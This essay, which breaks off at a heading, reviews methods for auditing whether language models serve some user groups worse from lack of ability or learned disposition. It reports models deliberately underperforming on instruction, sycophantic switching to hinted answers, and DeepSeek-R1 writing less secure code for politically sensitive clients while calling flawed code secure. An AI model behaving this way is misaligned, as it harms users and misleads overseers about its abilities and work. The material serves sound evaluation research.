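A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), found that a model can favor one answer letter while still responding to the content of the questions. When instructed to underperform, Llama-3-8B put about half of its answers on one letter but still did better on questions it normally got right (a correlation of −0.37 between difficulty and success). Under a more complicated instruction, it chose option I for 99.9 percent of questions and scored 9.9 percent, which is about chance. It normally got 38.4 percent right, so a chance score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

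### What larger models might change

Larger models are better at choosing a wrong answer on request. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked five sizes of Qwen3.5 to pick an incorrect option on three sets of four-option questions. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the right answer 47 to 69 percent of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, chose it 0.8 to 4.3 percent of the time, below the chance rate of 25 percent.

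Such a low score can be used to estimate how much the model knows. If the model avoids every answer it knows (w = 1), the earlier formula gives K = 1 − 4 × accuracy. On school science questions, 0.77 percent accuracy implies that the model knew about 97 percent of the answers, and it scored 97.5 percent when asked to answer correctly. On reading questions, the estimate is 83 percent, but the model normally scored 95 percent. It probably gave some right answers there because it failed to follow the instruction.

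Below-chance scores might therefore be more informative for today's large assistants than for Cacioli's small models. But researchers and clinicians use these tests to look for a behavior they already have in mind, which is avoiding the right answer. These experiments provide no evidence that a large model which learned to give one group worse answers would choose wrong options so consistently. It might just as well give vague answers or refuse, and a forced-choice score doesn't measure either properly.

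### Shuffling the options and comparing the errors

An auditor who finds a below-chance score for one group should first rule out a preference for one answer letter. Suppose a model always picks D when a question is in Swahili, and D is correct for only 10 percent of the questions. It will score 10 percent on a four-option test without working out any answers. Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model, showed such a preference in the analogy test *ADAGE* (2026), where it chose D 89.6 percent of the time. If the auditor asks each question four times, so that each option appears once at each letter, a model that always picks D will score exactly 25 percent.

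Shuffled multiple-choice options can also reveal that a model knew an answer it failed to give in its own words. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) takes questions that a model failed in open form and offers four options in four different orders. The model passes a question if it picks the right option in at least three orders and fails if it does so in at most one. A model that guessed at random each time would pass about 5 percent of questions and fail about 74 percent. In one set of English questions, four models together passed 643 times and failed 23 times.

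Some of those passes may come from ruling out implausible options rather than recognizing the right answer. As a control, the study removes the right answer and checks whether the model still settles on one option. For the parent who got no dose in Swahili, a pass that holds up under this control would be good evidence that the model had learned the dose but didn't produce it.

The next step is to see which wrong answers each group gets. Suppose 200 dosing questions offer the right dose, an adult's dose, a dose that is too low, and a recommendation to see a doctor without giving any dose. In English, the model makes 20 errors, 12 of which are the adult's dose. In Swahili, it makes 80 errors:

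- If 48 of them are the adult's dose, the favored error is the same in both languages and makes up the same share. The model probably has the same confusion in both but resolves it less often in Swahili.
- If the errors are spread evenly, the model is probably guessing, whether from ignorance or because it ignored the questions.
- If 70 of them recommend a doctor, a disposition to deflect becomes more likely. The auditor can replace that option with another wrong dose. If the model then picks the right dose, it knew the answer.

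Wrong answers often seem to be the same across languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares English answers with Chinese and Spanish ones, and finds that 225 pairs of wrong answers matched and 137 differed. *ADAGE* finds that different models also tend to choose the same wrong option, so an auditor should check whether other models make the same error before blaming one model's training.

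This comparison is more informative when each wrong option represents a particular misunderstanding, as in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026). Its wrong options include applying Western family norms and substituting Yoruba or Hausa customs. The questions are in both English and Igbo, so the answers can show whether a model falls back on Western assumptions in one language and guesses in the other. A two-option test can't show this, although less avoidance of the right answer is enough to push a model's score below chance.

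### When the wrong answer is a popular myth

The clinicians' inference assumes that someone who doesn't know the answer will find the wrong options no more attractive than the right one. TruthfulQA deliberately breaks this assumption by using common misconceptions as false options. A model that has learned from web pages that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years will choose that answer every time. It could score close to zero on such questions without knowing the right answers.

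Students make errors of this kind too. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examines a physics test on which misconceptions about force and motion lead students to choose particular wrong options.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six recent models had to match three short texts about happiness to their authors, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. Guessing would assign that text correctly in about 14 of 42 attempts, but DeepSeek V4 did so in 4. A result that low would happen by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. Yet the model had no hidden knowledge of the author's age. It seems to have taken formal writing as a sign of an adult, and Lee had deliberately chosen texts that contradict this stereotype.

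The lower TruthfulQA scores for less educated users are still evidence of unequal treatment, because a matched-pair comparison doesn't require a score below chance. Comparing languages is harder, because a myth may be more common in Swahili text than in English text. An auditor can replace the myth with ordinary wrong options and ask again in Swahili. If the model now picks the truth, the myth caused the earlier error, but the auditor still has to determine whether the model knew the truth or picked it only because the new options were less plausible. Removing the true answer as well, as *Knowing Without Naming* does, helps check for the second possibility.

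## Does the gap close with help, practice or more effort?

A model that fails a dosing question in Swahili may answer it correctly under better conditions. An auditor can give the model help that contains no information about doses, then check whether the gap between its Swahili and English answers closes. If it does, the model probably had the knowledge it seemed to lack.

School psychologists use the same idea with pupils who do badly on maths or reading tests. In a "can't do or won't do" assessment, they offer the pupil a prize for a better score on the same kind of test. A prize can't teach a skill, so if the score jumps, the pupil already had the skill and lacked motivation. If the score doesn't improve, the pupil probably needs teaching.

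### Four pupils and a box of prizes

*Training Teachers to Differentiate Instruction to Address Work Completion Problems in Math* (Kane, 2020) describes a 2004 study in which Gary Duhon and colleagues offered each of four struggling pupils a reward for improving a score by 50 percent. Two pupils managed it and two didn't. The researchers then alternated sessions that offered only a reward with sessions that offered instruction. The two who had responded to the reward did better with rewards and the other two did better with instruction, so the first test had correctly predicted which approach would work better for each pupil.

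In Denison's (2013) *Utility of an Error Analysis and Performance Deficit Assessment*, four third-grade pupils took a short test of mixed maths problems, then a similar one with a prize for beating their first score by 30 percent. All four won the prize. Their scores rose from 2 to 8, 5 to 8, 8 to 11 and 10 to 17 correct digits per minute, which suggested that they had a "won't do" problem, meaning a lack of motivation rather than skill.

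If that was right, rewards alone should have been enough when the pupils later practiced separate skills, such as double-digit subtraction. But rewards alone worked for only 1 of 12 skills. Five more improved when the pupils also got instruction, and the other six improved before anyone offered rewards or instruction, perhaps because the pupils took repeated tests and heard their scores.

A pupil who goes from 8 to 11 correct digits per minute when offered a prize has some unused ability, but is still far from the benchmark of 30. Many pupils lack both motivation and skill. Denison cites nine reading studies covering 35 pupils, of whom 9 percent had only a motivation problem, 51 percent only a skill problem, and 40 percent both. A language gap that shrinks from 30 points to 20 with help may likewise have more than one cause.

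When one cause is rare, even a fairly good test will often diagnose it wrongly. Suppose 10 of 100 pupils lack only motivation. If the test identifies 9 of them but also flags 18 of the other 90 by chance, two-thirds of its "won't do" diagnoses will be wrong. *False Discovery Rates When Engaging in Skill Versus Performance Deficit Analysis* (2020) finds that testing pupils without and with the reward, then repeating both steps, keeps such errors reasonably low for reading. Subtraction needed three rounds, and no design in the study kept errors low enough for multiplication. Repetition is easier with a language model because it can't improve through practice between rounds.

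### Paying pupils to try harder

An audit also has to compare groups, as Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) did in *Measuring Success in Education*. They tested whether American pupils do worse than pupils in Shanghai on international maths tests partly because they don't try as hard. They gave 447 American and 280 Shanghai pupils a 25-question test. Just before it began, some of the Americans received 25 one-dollar bills and learned they would lose one for each question they got wrong or left blank. Some of the Shanghai pupils got a similar offer in Chinese currency. Because the offer was a surprise, it could change how hard pupils tried but not how much they had studied.

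The money raised American scores by about 1.4 to 1.6 questions and Shanghai scores by about 0.2, which could easily be chance. A statistically significant increase and a nonsignificant one can be nearly the same size, so Gneezy and colleagues tested the difference between these two directly and found that it was significant too (p = 0.011). A ceiling on scores probably doesn't explain the weak response in Shanghai, because the largest improvement there was at the best school.

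The payment closed only a small part of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the Shanghai pupils still got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans. The weakest American pupils attempted more questions when paid but hardly improved their scores, as one would expect if they didn't know the material.

### What can replace a reward for a model?

Offering a model 25 dollars only adds words to its prompt. Auditors need other kinds of help, and each can remove a different obstacle:

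| Help | Obstacle it may remove | What else it may do |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer instruction, such as "state the dose in milligrams" | The model deflects or misreads what the user wants | Override caution that was appropriate |
| Worked examples | An unfamiliar type of question | Supply the missing fact or method |
| Room to reason | Too little computation, or a fact that is hard to recall | Let the model work out something it never learned |
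| Repeated attempts, keeping the most common answer | Random variation | Reinforce a consistent error |
| Brief fine-tuning (extra training) | A habit that prompts don't change | Teach the missing facts |

None of these isolates effort as well as a prize, which should affect only effort. A clearer instruction comes closest, because it adds no medical knowledge.

### Stored facts that are hard to recall

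Letting a model reason before it answers can help it recall facts that it can't produce directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

The researchers first checked whether each model had stored, or "encoded", a fact. They showed it the Wikipedia text up to just before the answer, then asked it to continue the sentence or to answer a question about the missing name, date or place. The model had to respond without reasoning, so it couldn't work the answer out. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's answers to either task were right.

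The model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the surrounding text. Two questions followed the direction of the text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26 to 34 percent. When allowed to reason, they still missed 11 to 12 percent. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 percent of the facts it hadn't encoded.

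Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. More varied guessing can't be the main explanation, because reasoning made the models more consistently right on the same question. The facts are also simple, so there should be little to work out. But the facts a model hasn't encoded are probably more obscure, which could explain some of the difference in recovery between them and the encoded facts.

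An auditor could adapt this test to the fever medicine by showing the model a Swahili leaflet that stops just before the dose. If the model completes the leaflet correctly but fails to answer the parent's question, it can produce the dose in Swahili. The leaflet must not contain other doses from which the model could calculate the missing one.

### The same help for both groups

Most help raises everyone's scores, so the auditor should give the same help to both groups and test whether it benefits one of them more. Statisticians call this an interaction. Here is an invented example with dosing questions:

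| | English | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| With reasoning | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The gap shrinks by 20 points, but some of that would happen even if reasoning helped equally in both languages. In English, reasoning raises the odds of a right answer from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. The same factor would raise the Swahili score from 50 to 69 percent and shrink the gap to 21 points. Only the further rise to 80 percent suggests an obstacle that affected Swahili more.

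The choice of scale can reverse a result. Among facts that Gemini-3-Pro had encoded, reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning helps most where recall is weakest. But recall started at 63.3 percent for the rare facts and 84.6 percent for the popular ones, which left the popular facts only 15.4 points to gain. Measured in odds, reasoning helped more with the popular facts, multiplying their odds of recall by about 4.3, compared with 2.9 for the rare ones.

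The paper's other example is stronger because reverse questions gained more than direct ones on both scales. GPT-5's recall rose by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which multiplied the odds of recall by about 4.7 and 3.8 respectively. An auditor should report both scales and be wary of a conclusion that holds on only one.

Ceilings on scores can also mislead here. In *Conditional Learning Deficits in Children with ADHD can be Reduced*, the comparison group of children without ADHD didn't benefit significantly from a more specific system of rewards, possibly because they were already doing nearly as well as the task allowed.

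Interactions take a lot of data to measure. With a separate set of 200 questions for each of the four conditions above, the 20-point change has a margin of error of about 11 points. Asking the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces that margin.

The same help may have different effects in different languages. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, all five models tested almost always reasoned in English, whatever language the question was in. Letting a model reason about a Swahili question may therefore lead it to translate the question into English as well as giving it more computation. To separate the effect of translation from that of computation, the auditor could make the model reason in Swahili in one condition and in English in another.

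A placebo can show whether the content of the help matters. The same study started the models' reasoning with a sentence that supplied the key name, and also tested that sentence with the name left out. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 20.6 percent to 21.2 percent without the name and to 22.2 percent with it. More than a third of the improvement therefore came without the name, although the sentence without the name had almost no effect on two other models.

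### Revealing or teaching?

Fine-tuning can change habits that a prompt can't, but it can also give the model knowledge it lacked. An auditor who trains a model on Swahili dosing questions and their answers may close the gap whether or not the model already knew the doses. The training examples should therefore be unrelated to the facts in the test.

The study of transfer across scripts comes close to this. It fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 387 examples and GPT-OSS-120B on 599. The examples, drafted by another model, show how to reason about what an oddly spelled name might refer to before answering. In one, a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out is followed by reasoning that the name probably refers to the video game Zelda. Whether the answers were right mattered little, because the examples were meant to teach a way of reasoning rather than facts.

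Both models improved modestly, with larger gains on questions written in a different script from the fact's source language. On ECLeKTic, a 12-language test of facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, Qwen's accuracy rose from 18.1 to 18.9 percent overall and from 15.1 to 16.3 percent in non-Latin scripts. The models had probably stored some facts that they were failing to use.

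These gains are small, though. The study estimates that a difference in script lowers accuracy on ECLeKTic by about 12 percentage points, after accounting for how well the models read each language. Either most of the missing answers have another cause, or a few hundred examples of careful reasoning about names are a weak way to recover them.

Researchers can judge whether training revealed an ability or taught it by checking whether the model can do more afterward than the examples could have taught it. This is a better test than counting the examples, because twenty examples that each state a dose can teach twenty doses, while six hundred examples about place names teach none.

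Two controls help the auditor judge whether training taught the model something new or brought out knowledge it already had. The first is to include questions about an invented medicine, whose dose no model could have learned. If accuracy rises on those questions too, the model has learned something about the test, such as which kind of option tends to be right. The second is to give the same training to a weaker model that doesn't know the doses even in English. If its Swahili score rises just as much, the training probably taught something new. A score that jumps after the first few dozen examples and then levels off suggests existing knowledge more than a slow, steady rise does, but this is weaker evidence because some skills are quick to learn.

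Unrelated examples can still teach a skill that the test requires. Swahili recipes contain no medical doses, but training on them might improve how the model reads Swahili numbers. If its dosing answers then improve, the model already had the dosing information but lacked a language skill that the questions required, which is still a competence gap. Training on Swahili stories without numbers would help show whether reading numbers was the problem.

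### What a closed or open gap leaves uncertain

If a gap closes with help, the model had the ability, but a disposition or poor access could have kept it from using it. The kind of help that works suggests which. If "state the dose in milligrams" closes the gap, the model could evidently recall the dose but wasn't giving it, which makes a disposition more likely. If that instruction fails and adding the medicine's English name works, poor access is more likely. In a matched-pair audit, poor access is already unlikely, so help that closes the gap is stronger evidence of a disposition, provided the auditor has ruled out distraction by the biography.

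Equal scores can also hide unequal ability. *Motivational Influences on Performance Monitoring and Cognitive Control Across the Adult Lifespan* warns that older adults may make up for a decline with extra effort that they can't sustain. A model might similarly need 300 words of reasoning to find a dose in English and 1,500 in Swahili. The auditor should record how much reasoning each answer took and compare the languages under the same reasoning limit, because a product that cuts reasoning short to save money would bring the gap back.

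A gap may stay open only because the help was the wrong kind. Kane notes that a reward may fail because the pupil doesn't want it enough. *Raising the Stakes for Online Learning* found that offering 50 cents per question didn't improve learning, but couldn't determine whether the sum was too small, stakes didn't matter, or people were already trying their hardest. If a translation leaves out a child's weight, more reasoning won't let the model recover it. A model trained to conceal an ability might also keep concealing it despite the help.

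The auditor can reduce this uncertainty by first trying the help on facts the model is known to have, such as ones it can fill in from a Swahili text but can't give when asked. If the help recovers none of these facts, its failure on the dosing questions means very little. If it recovers 60 percent of them but hardly any of the doses, the model probably never learned the doses.

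## What can a model's internal states add?

Psychologists infer ability and bias from behavior because they can't read a person's mind. An auditor with a model's weights can also record every number the model computes between question and answer, change some of them, and run the same question again. This may show whether a model that sends a Swahili-speaking parent to a clinic instead of giving the dose had the information it needed to give it.

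### Reading, pushing and swapping states

A language model processes a prompt in several dozen layers. In each layer, it computes an internal state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. A token's state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model uses the last token's state to pick the next word.

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from these states. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results:

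score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Researchers fit a probe's weights on some prompts and test them on others. If new true statements reliably score higher than new false ones, the model's internal states contain information about which statements are true.

Steering tests whether changing a model's internal states changes its behavior. Researchers average the states for two kinds of prompt, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's states while it answers. If moving the states toward "expert user" makes the answers more technical, that direction can influence the answers.

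Researchers can also swap states between a base model and its post-trained version. The two share an architecture and starting weights, so each can usually process the other's states. If copying some of the post-trained model's states into the base model makes it answer like the post-trained one, those states carry the difference in how the two models answer.

### Encoded but misread

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik described human judgment with a lens model. Someone judging whether a stranger is honest has to rely on cues such as eye contact. The judgment may be poor because the cues are weak evidence of honesty, or because the person gives them the wrong weight. With people, researchers have to infer those weights from the judgments.

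In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock divides a language model's judgment into two steps, or lenses. The model first encodes the cues in its internal states, then reads those states out as an answer. A probe tests only the encoding, while the answer depends on both steps. If a model's states separate right doses from wrong ones equally well in English and Swahili but its Swahili answers are worse, the problem is probably in the readout.

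Laubrock's main test asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters. Most of them gave nearly every text the same answer, so Laubrock calculated sensitivity (d') from how strongly each model preferred the word "AI" to the word "human". On this measure, 0 is chance:

| Texts | Probes (median d') | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
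|---|---|---|---|
| 300 short chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| 103 newspaper passages | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| 238 textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, with a d' of 1.73 on the chat messages, so the probes didn't uncover any deep knowledge. The models had encoded ordinary features of style, but when answering they mostly failed to use these features or used them the wrong way.

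Post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.56). Average d' fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two. The effect varied with the wording of the question, and d' fell under all three wordings tested in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type.

### Why a shifted criterion can't push sensitivity below chance

A negative d' means that human texts tended to produce a stronger preference for "AI" than AI texts did. Suppose a model's preference for "AI" is 1 and 2 for two human texts, and −1 and 0 for two AI texts. A criterion shift moves the threshold for calling a text AI, which changes how many texts get that label but can't reverse their order. As the threshold drops, the model will always label both human texts AI before either AI text.

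Laubrock's measure doesn't involve a threshold at all. It starts from the chance that a random AI text gets a stronger "AI" preference than a random human text:

d' = √2 × z(chance)

If that chance is 30 percent, d' is −0.74, wherever the model sets its criterion.

None of the four commercial models in a pilot test labeled more than 16 percent of the AI chat messages "AI", so all four seemed similarly reluctant to use the label. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked an AI message as more AI-like than a human one 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was only 20 to 34 percent. Lowering the threshold for answering "AI" would therefore have helped Claude catch AI messages, but it would have made GPT-5.4-mini mislabel human messages first.

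A rule for spotting AI text can work on one kind of text and score below chance on another, so a negative d' doesn't show that a model secretly recognized the AI texts. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI, but in these chats the human messages had more long words and adjectives. Even a probe trained on the newspaper passages got the chats backward, with a median d' of −0.46 in the Gemma models.

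### What post-training repaired

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but several of those models answered poorly. The d' of Apertus's answers was −0.88 before post-training and 4.54 afterward, the highest value the test allows. OLMo 2's d' rose from 0.80 to 3.10. Two other base models already answered perfectly.

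In Apertus and OLMo 2 before post-training, a probe trained on simple statements classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. It seems to have tracked whether the city and country in a statement belonged together, regardless of the "not".

Post-training barely changed most models' judgments of assorted facts. OLMo 2's answers had a d' of 1.79 before post-training and 1.84 after. A probe of the base model reached 2.15, only slightly better than the model's own answers, so its knowledge was probably the main limit.

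To locate the change in the authorship judgments, Laubrock took both Apertus and OLMo 2 and swapped states between the base model and the version from the first stage of post-training. Halfway through the network, swapping the states for the textbook summary had almost no effect. Swapping the states for the words after it, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference. Apertus's base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42, and its post-trained version rose from −0.04 to 0.41.

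By that depth, the two versions differed mainly in how they used the text to answer the question. In Apertus's lower layers, though, part of the difference was also in the states for the text. The base model's −0.42 is worse than the post-trained model's own score, so a hybrid can behave unlike either of the models it combines.

### What two thousand labels can do

Laubrock then tested whether training data could set the direction of the answers. All versions of OLMo 2 in this experiment received the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some also received 1,994 German news texts labeled as human or AI, with either correct or random labels. These are the d' values of their answers:

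| Test texts | No added labels | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training the model on correct labels for news greatly improved its answers about news and textbooks but made its answers about chats worse than chance. A probe's d' for the chats was 1.42 before training and 1.32 after, so the model's encoding of them had hardly changed. Its answers about individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with a probe for AI-written news that Laubrock had fitted in the original base model, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Training had apparently taught the model to rely on features that identify AI-written news but mislead on chats.

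A gap between groups of users could arise in the same way. If the practice conversations teach a model which English phrases signal a dangerous medical request, similar phrases in Swahili may trigger caution even when they are harmless. This could happen even if every label in the data were correct. However, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary post-training harmed the authorship judgments in this way, because the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline.

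### A hidden estimate of the user

A model may give two users similar answers even though its internal states represent them differently. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such differences in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged the models' internal states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences from beginners. A user's expertise score is how far the model's state lies along the resulting direction.

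The models answered 2,000 work-related questions, each followed by a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The expertise scores were higher for adults than for children, and usually higher when the user's job matched the question. But they also varied with demographic details irrelevant to expertise. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

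The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but users who said they had a low income got simpler answers. Reading level is a crude measure, though, because two answers about a medicine can be equally complex even if only one includes the warning.

Steering showed that the expertise direction can affect behavior. Pushing the states toward expertise raised the reading level, and pushing them away lowered it. In a separate test with 111 résumés, pushing away from expertise cut the share of candidates that Llama-3-8B would hire from 95.3 to 41.2 percent.

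The hiring test is weaker evidence of hidden bias than Fuentes and Mueller suggest. They conclude that the internal signals differed between demographic groups, but their detailed results show no significant racial or gender differences in hiring rates or expertise scores. Gemma-2-9B's average scores, for example, ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3.

Strong steering can also change a model's answers when the natural difference between users is too small to matter. If the model's internal states for two users differ by 1 unit and the answers change only after steering by 20, the difference is probably harmless in ordinary use. An auditor should therefore steer by the amount that separates the two users, and compare the result with steering by the same amount in a random direction.

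Users can run a version of this test themselves. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dashboard that Chen and colleagues built in 2024. It uses probes to display a chatbot's internal representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change that representation. Seeing the display helped participants expose biased behavior. A probe might also reveal whether OLMo2, which never guessed that users writing in AAVE were Black, had encoded their race anyway.

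### Information that the model may not use

A probe may find information that plays no part in the model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for steering them. Across three models and ten depths, the best direction for detection differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 cases. One reason is that a probe can use anything that accompanies a concept, whether or not it affects the answer.

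A probe can also learn the task from its own training examples. An auditor who trains one on right and wrong doses should test it on medicines left out of its training, and check that a classifier using only the wording can't do as well. If the probe passes both checks, the model has probably stored something about the right doses.

Even then, a model that encodes the information is competent only if it can give the answer under some suitable conditions. In Laubrock's study, adding 16 labeled examples to the prompt improved answers about the chats in 8 of 11 tests, but the post-trained model still did worse in all five comparisons with a base model. If no reasonable help gets the model to give the dose in Swahili, the parent faces a competence gap, even though a probe can find the dose.

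### Grammar that models know but don't report

Hu and Frank's grammar tests showed that output probabilities can reveal knowledge without a probe. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Hu and Levy (2023) tested six older models in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* and found that these probabilities generally revealed at least as much as direct questions did.

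In October 2026 Chen and Jumelet extended this comparison to 101 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*. Their test has 121,305 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one with an agreement error. These are the average scores for the largest model in each of six families, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| | Grammatical sentence is more probable | Model picks it when asked | Difference |
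|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 81.9% | 70.1% | 11.8 points |
| Post-trained models | 78.3% | 69.6% | 8.7 points |

Post-trained models have some grammatical knowledge that they don't express in chat, but the difference between the accuracy of a model's probabilities and the accuracy of its answers was even larger in the base models. Languages with a large difference before post-training tended to have a large one afterward. The average difference shrank because the probabilities became less accurate, while the answers did not improve.

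For languages with very little web text, the probabilities were often close to chance too, so they revealed little hidden knowledge. But putting a short introduction in the same language before the sentences raised the scores, so even the probabilities may understate what a model has learned.

### When did the gap first appear?

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can help show when a gap arose. If the base model serves two groups equally well and a gap appears only after post-training, a learned disposition is a likely cause. If the base model already has the gap, the cause could be either a competence gap or a learned disposition, because pretraining shapes tendencies as well as knowledge.

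Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, offer a clear example, although it involves misleading hints rather than groups of users. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. Then they counted how often a model abandoned a right answer for the hinted one:

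| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Missing knowledge can't explain the switches, because each model had answered those questions correctly without the hint. In the first four families, the base models' internal states also contained only weak information about which hints would later mislead the post-trained version. A disposition learned in post-training is therefore the best explanation for those families.

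A low count for a base model is informative only if the model's answers depended on the questions. A model that always chose B would also have a low count, because it would never switch. Base models often handle questions badly, so an auditor should first check that the base model can do the task for both groups.

The developmental test could also place a tendency's origin too early, because a tendency from one model's post-training could enter the next model's pretraining data. This may be why the Qwen base model followed hints so readily, since its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

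Studies have linked models' biases to both post-training and pretraining. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a study in which post-trained models favored female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, while base models showed much weaker effects. By contrast, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the post-training data of different base models and found that their cognitive biases depended mostly on the base model.

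Pretraining and post-training may both contribute to a single gap. In the expertise study by Fuentes and Mueller, the base models already ranked demographic groups in mostly the same order as the post-trained ones, but the gap in reading level between high- and low-income users appeared only after post-training. The models may have learned the association in pretraining and learned to act on it in post-training.

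### Damage from post-training

A gap that first appears in post-training may also come from damage to the model's competence. In Chen and Jumelet's grammar study, the probability-based score fell after post-training from 97.9 to 94.5 percent in the languages with the most web text, and from 65.3 to 62.5 percent in those with the least. The drops are similar in points, but guessing would score 50 percent, so the first group lost about 7 percent of its advantage over chance and the second about 18 percent.

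Some of this loss may come from the format, because the base models were tested on plain sentences and the post-trained models on sentences inside a chat template. To the extent that the loss is real, post-training has created a competence gap. Training a model mostly on conversations in a few large languages could create such a gap without teaching the model to treat anyone differently.

An auditor can look for damage by running the same probe on the model before and after post-training. If the probe separates right from wrong Swahili doses equally well both times but the answers get worse, the knowledge probably survived, and the auditor should look for a disposition or a misreading. If the probe gets worse too, damage is more likely. Both can happen together. In Laubrock's authorship tests, four of the six families lost some of the information available where the answer is formed and also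 read it out badly.

### Models that outsiders can't open

Outside auditors can't apply most of these methods to closed commercial models. Even output probabilities may be unavailable. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

An auditor can ask a closed model for confidence ratings, as Laubrock did, or study an open model as a stand-in. But most of the experiments on internal states used models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and Laubrock warns that the below-chance judgments might be weaker or absent in larger ones. Claude 3 Opus gave a less educated Iranian user much worse science answers, and only Anthropic can check whether its base model had the same gap.

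## What do the tests say about DeepSeek-R1's insecure code?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Outsiders can download and examine the model, which makes it a good case for applying these methods together. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. R1 also often refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

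### Fifty tasks for 121 clients

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. Each task stayed the same while the system prompt changed who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The system prompt had 121 wordings, including one with no client. R1 answered each task five times under each wording, for 250 answers per wording and 30,250 in total. Another language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

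R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when the prompt named no client. When the code was for an industrial control system (software that runs equipment such as power stations) based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the baseline rate. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong.

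One task was to write code that handles PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt mentioned no client. When the client was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code and produced PHP that wouldn't run, but still described the result as a "secure foundation".

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web app for a Uyghur community. R1 built sign-up and admin pages but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the admin page. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords insecurely. A football fan club's website had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives neither a rate for it nor the number of repetitions.

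### Five explanations

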